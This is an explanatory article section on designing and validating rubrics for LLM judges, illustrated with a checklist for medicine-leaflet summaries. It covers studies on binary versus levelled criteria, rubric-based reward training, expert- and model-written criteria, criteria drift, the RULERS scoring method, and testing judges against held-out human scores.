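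Better wording alone would probably not remove most of this disagreement. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in the verdicts but at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it is easy to provide. A prompt for judging leaflet summaries should at least include the leaflet and specify who will read the summary.

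### Levels or yes-or-no items

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls yes-or-no criteria "atomic", because the judge decides only whether an output meets each one, not how well. A yes-or-no criterion suits the blood thinner warning, which a summary either includes or leaves out. Natural phrasing comes in degrees, so levels suit it better. If it is turned into a yes-or-no item, the judge has to choose a cutoff, and the developer may not know what cutoff the judge used.

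Judges match human labels more often on yes-or-no items, partly because there are fewer answers to choose from. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations that a language model had labeled. It matched 87.0% of the labels for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, and 38% to 58% for four criteria with levels. On those four, it came within one level of the label 85% to 93% of the time. The test had only one yes-or-no criterion, so the gap may be due to that criterion's subject as much as its format.

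*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring with and without partial credit on the same criteria. Three LLM judges assessed long research reports by AI agents, and their verdicts were compared with those of nine human experts. Macro-F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 when the only options were "satisfied" and "not satisfied", and between 0.53 and 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was added. Three verdicts are harder to match by luck than two, so the drop exaggerates the harm from partial credit. But partial credit brought little benefit, because the three agents ranked in the same order either way.

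Two judges can apply the same checklist with different strictness. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges apply 931 weighted yes-or-no criteria to reports from three research agents. Both ranked the agents in the same order, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's agent 0.620 and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 0.771. The judges disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

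### Training models on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues tested the value of written criteria in a different way, by using judges' scores to train a model, Qwen2.5 7B. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and the training made the model more likely to write the kinds of answers that scored high. If a judge rewards the wrong things, training should make the model's answers worse, or at least improve them less.

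One version of the judge rated answers from 1 to 10 with no criteria, only labels for the ends of the range ("very poor" and "excellent"). Another version used the same range, but its prompt listed criteria for the specific question. In the main experiments, training with the criteria improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training without them. The improvement was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

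A further experiment used HealthBench questions for the training as well, with 1,000 others held back for the test.

| What the judge had when rating answers from 1 to 10 | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
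| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |

The best criteria raised the score by 12.0 percentage points, although a reference answer alone raised it by 7.8. HealthBench also grades with lists of criteria, which may favour a model that learned from similar lists. GPQA-Diamond does not have this problem because each question has one correct option, and the gain there was smaller.

The benefit also depended on the judge. In runs with four judges, criteria raised the trained model's score by 4.7 points with Qwen 7B as the judge, 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini and only 0.1 with Qwen 14B.

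These results favour written criteria more strongly than they favour calculating the score from a checklist. When the judge answered each item separately and a formula combined the answers using fixed weights, the trained model did slightly worse than when the judge read the whole list and chose one score. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional did no harm (38.8% without them and 37.2% with them). However, a weighted checklist is easier to audit, and a developer who needs a firm rule about missing warnings can't leave the weighting to the judge.

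### Who should write the guidelines

The guidelines should come from people who know what a good answer requires. For the leaflet, a pharmacist could decide which warnings are essential, and patients could point out the phrases they don't understand.

Sharma and colleagues used three people for each of their 101 research tasks. One wrote the task and its criteria, another reviewed them until the two agreed, and a third made an independent final check. This process produced 2,593 criteria with weights from −5 to 5. Criteria with a weight of 4 or 5 in either direction determine whether an answer is acceptable.

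Two changes to the wording had opposite effects. Adding short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy, raised macro-F1 by 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points. Having a language model expand each criterion with qualifiers and further examples lowered it by 15 to 22 points. The experts probably based their verdicts on the original wording, so the added words may have lowered the score by changing what the criteria meant.

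#### Drafts written by a model

In Dhole and Agichtein's experiment, question-specific criteria written by HealthBench's physicians worked better than general criteria or no criteria. Good and bad answers often met the same general criteria, so they tied. But the test probably overstates the advantage of specific criteria, because a model wrote the bad answers by following criteria from unrelated questions. Dhole and Agichtein then examined how well a model can write criteria from the question alone.

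When asked to draft criteria, Qwen3 14B wrote sensible but vague ones. For example, one question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' criteria included raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first and massaging the uterus after heavy bleeding. Most of the model's ten criteria were about urgency and transfer in general.

The draft also had five items with negative points that the model had mistakenly worded as good behaviour, such as avoiding a definite diagnosis. An ideal answer would meet all ten items, gain 17 points, lose 17 and score 0. This kind of mistake may help explain why physician-written answers averaged −0.035 when scored with the model's unaided drafts and 0.366 when scored with the physicians' criteria. A penalty item should describe the fault, so that the judge marks it as met only when the answer has that fault.

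Models write better criteria when they have human-written criteria or reference answers to work from. When Dhole and Agichtein gave the model human-written criteria for similar questions, the correlation between scores from its drafts and scores from the physicians' criteria rose from 0.426 to 0.545. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, criteria a model derived from reference answers worked about as well as the physicians' own. A model can therefore draft criteria for a pharmacist, but it needs the pharmacist's material, and someone has to check the signs and the wording.

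#### Criteria drift

Even experts rarely get the guidelines right before they have seen some answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners create automatic checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

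Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake. Others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them started with a rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun, and failed any output that broke it. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

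The study was small, and each session lasted about an hour, so it doesn't show whether standards eventually stop changing. Shankar and colleagues suspect they may not, because new outputs keep raising new questions. They also note that methods such as AutoCalibrate assume a fixed set of expert scores.

The criteria in the leaflet checklist would probably change during grading too. A summary might advise patients to "ask your doctor if you take other medicines", and the developer would have to decide whether that counts as a warning about blood thinners. One participant suggested grading about 20 summaries before finalizing the checklist, which makes sense. Whenever the criteria change, someone should regrade the earlier summaries, or the human scores will mix two standards.

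### Fixing the interpretation, the evidence and the scale

A judge can still interpret final guidelines differently for each text. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a three-stage method designed to limit this without changing the judge model.

A language model converts the human rubric into a checklist once, so that the judge applies the same interpretation to every text. For student essays, the checklist had 20 items in four groups: position, evidence, organization and language. The judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. Across three conversions of the essay rubric, one of the 60 items had no basis in the rubric. A person should read the checklist before the judge uses it, because the judge would apply a mistake like that to every text.

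A judging prompt should require the judge to support its decisions with exact quotations. Software numbers the sentences beforehand, then checks that each quotation appears where the judge located it. In one essay about the Seagoing Cowboys programme, the judge cited the misspelling "oppurtunity" as evidence about language. For broad qualities such as organization, the judge may cite a paragraph or flag its decision as uncertain.

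The marks then become a score for each group. If five items get 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the essay has 6 of 10 possible points. On a range of 1 to 6, that is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.

**Matching the human scale.** A statistical model trained on 200 human-scored texts combines the group scores with other information, including the text's length and the judge's confidence. A second adjustment makes the final scores follow the human distribution. If people gave a 6 to the top 5% of the 200 texts, roughly the top 5% will get a 6. The Seagoing Cowboys essay had group scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, and its final score was 4, the same as the human score.

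The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Direct scoring also used the human rubric, so the comparison tests what RULERS adds to an ordinary rubric prompt. The middle column shows the direct scores after the scale-matching stage.

| Texts | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, matched to human scale | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| American student essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
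| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Sentences generated from data (WebNLG) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |

Matching the scale provided about a third of the total gain on the essays and slightly more than half on the other texts. The checklist and the quotations may account for only part of the remaining gain, because longer essays often get higher marks and RULERS, unlike the adjusted direct scores, could use text length to predict the human score.

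The quotations seem to matter more for auditing than for agreement. Removing them lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.05, which is within or close to the margin of error. A quotation check also can't prove that the quoted words support the decision, and it doesn't help with omissions, because a judge can't quote a warning that the summary left out. The judge could instead quote the leaflet's warning and then any matching words in the summary.

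The evidence for RULERS was weakest on summaries, the task closest to the leaflet example. With only 100 human-scored texts for the last stage, its kappa was 0.339, below the 0.374 for direct scoring with the same adjustment. Two Llama judges also agreed with people more when they used a simpler checklist method than when they used RULERS. On the essays, RULERS used more than three times as many tokens as direct scoring, so a developer should try direct scoring with the adjustment first.

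### Testing against held-out human scores

The effect of a detailed rubric varies between models, so a developer has to test the finished guidelines with the judge that will use them. The test needs human scores for texts the developer did not use to write the criteria, choose the examples or match the scale. If the developer revises the guidelines in response to the results, the next test needs new texts.

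For the leaflet checklist, two or more people could independently grade 100 new summaries. How often they agree with each other indicates how much agreement to expect from the judge. If the judge matches them on the blood thinner item for 85 of the 100 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate is about 78% to 92%. Twenty summaries would be too few to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one.

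*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a standard for passing such a test. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics graded 159 responses without seeing one another's verdicts or the automatic grader's. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician settled the cases where those two disagreed. The automatic grader passed if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average.

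Comparing the judge with individual experts is fairer than expecting perfect agreement. But the confidence interval rule is easier to pass with a smaller test, because the interval is wider. A developer who uses this rule should choose the number of texts in advance.

The developer should also run the original range-only prompt through the same test. If it ranks the summaries and separates safe from unsafe ones as well as the checklist does, the checklist's only added benefit is that it explains the scores. The developer should also check the judge's accuracy on each checklist item, because a judge can do well on average while missing most of the summaries that leave out the blood thinner warning. In that case, a pharmacist should keep checking for the warning by hand.
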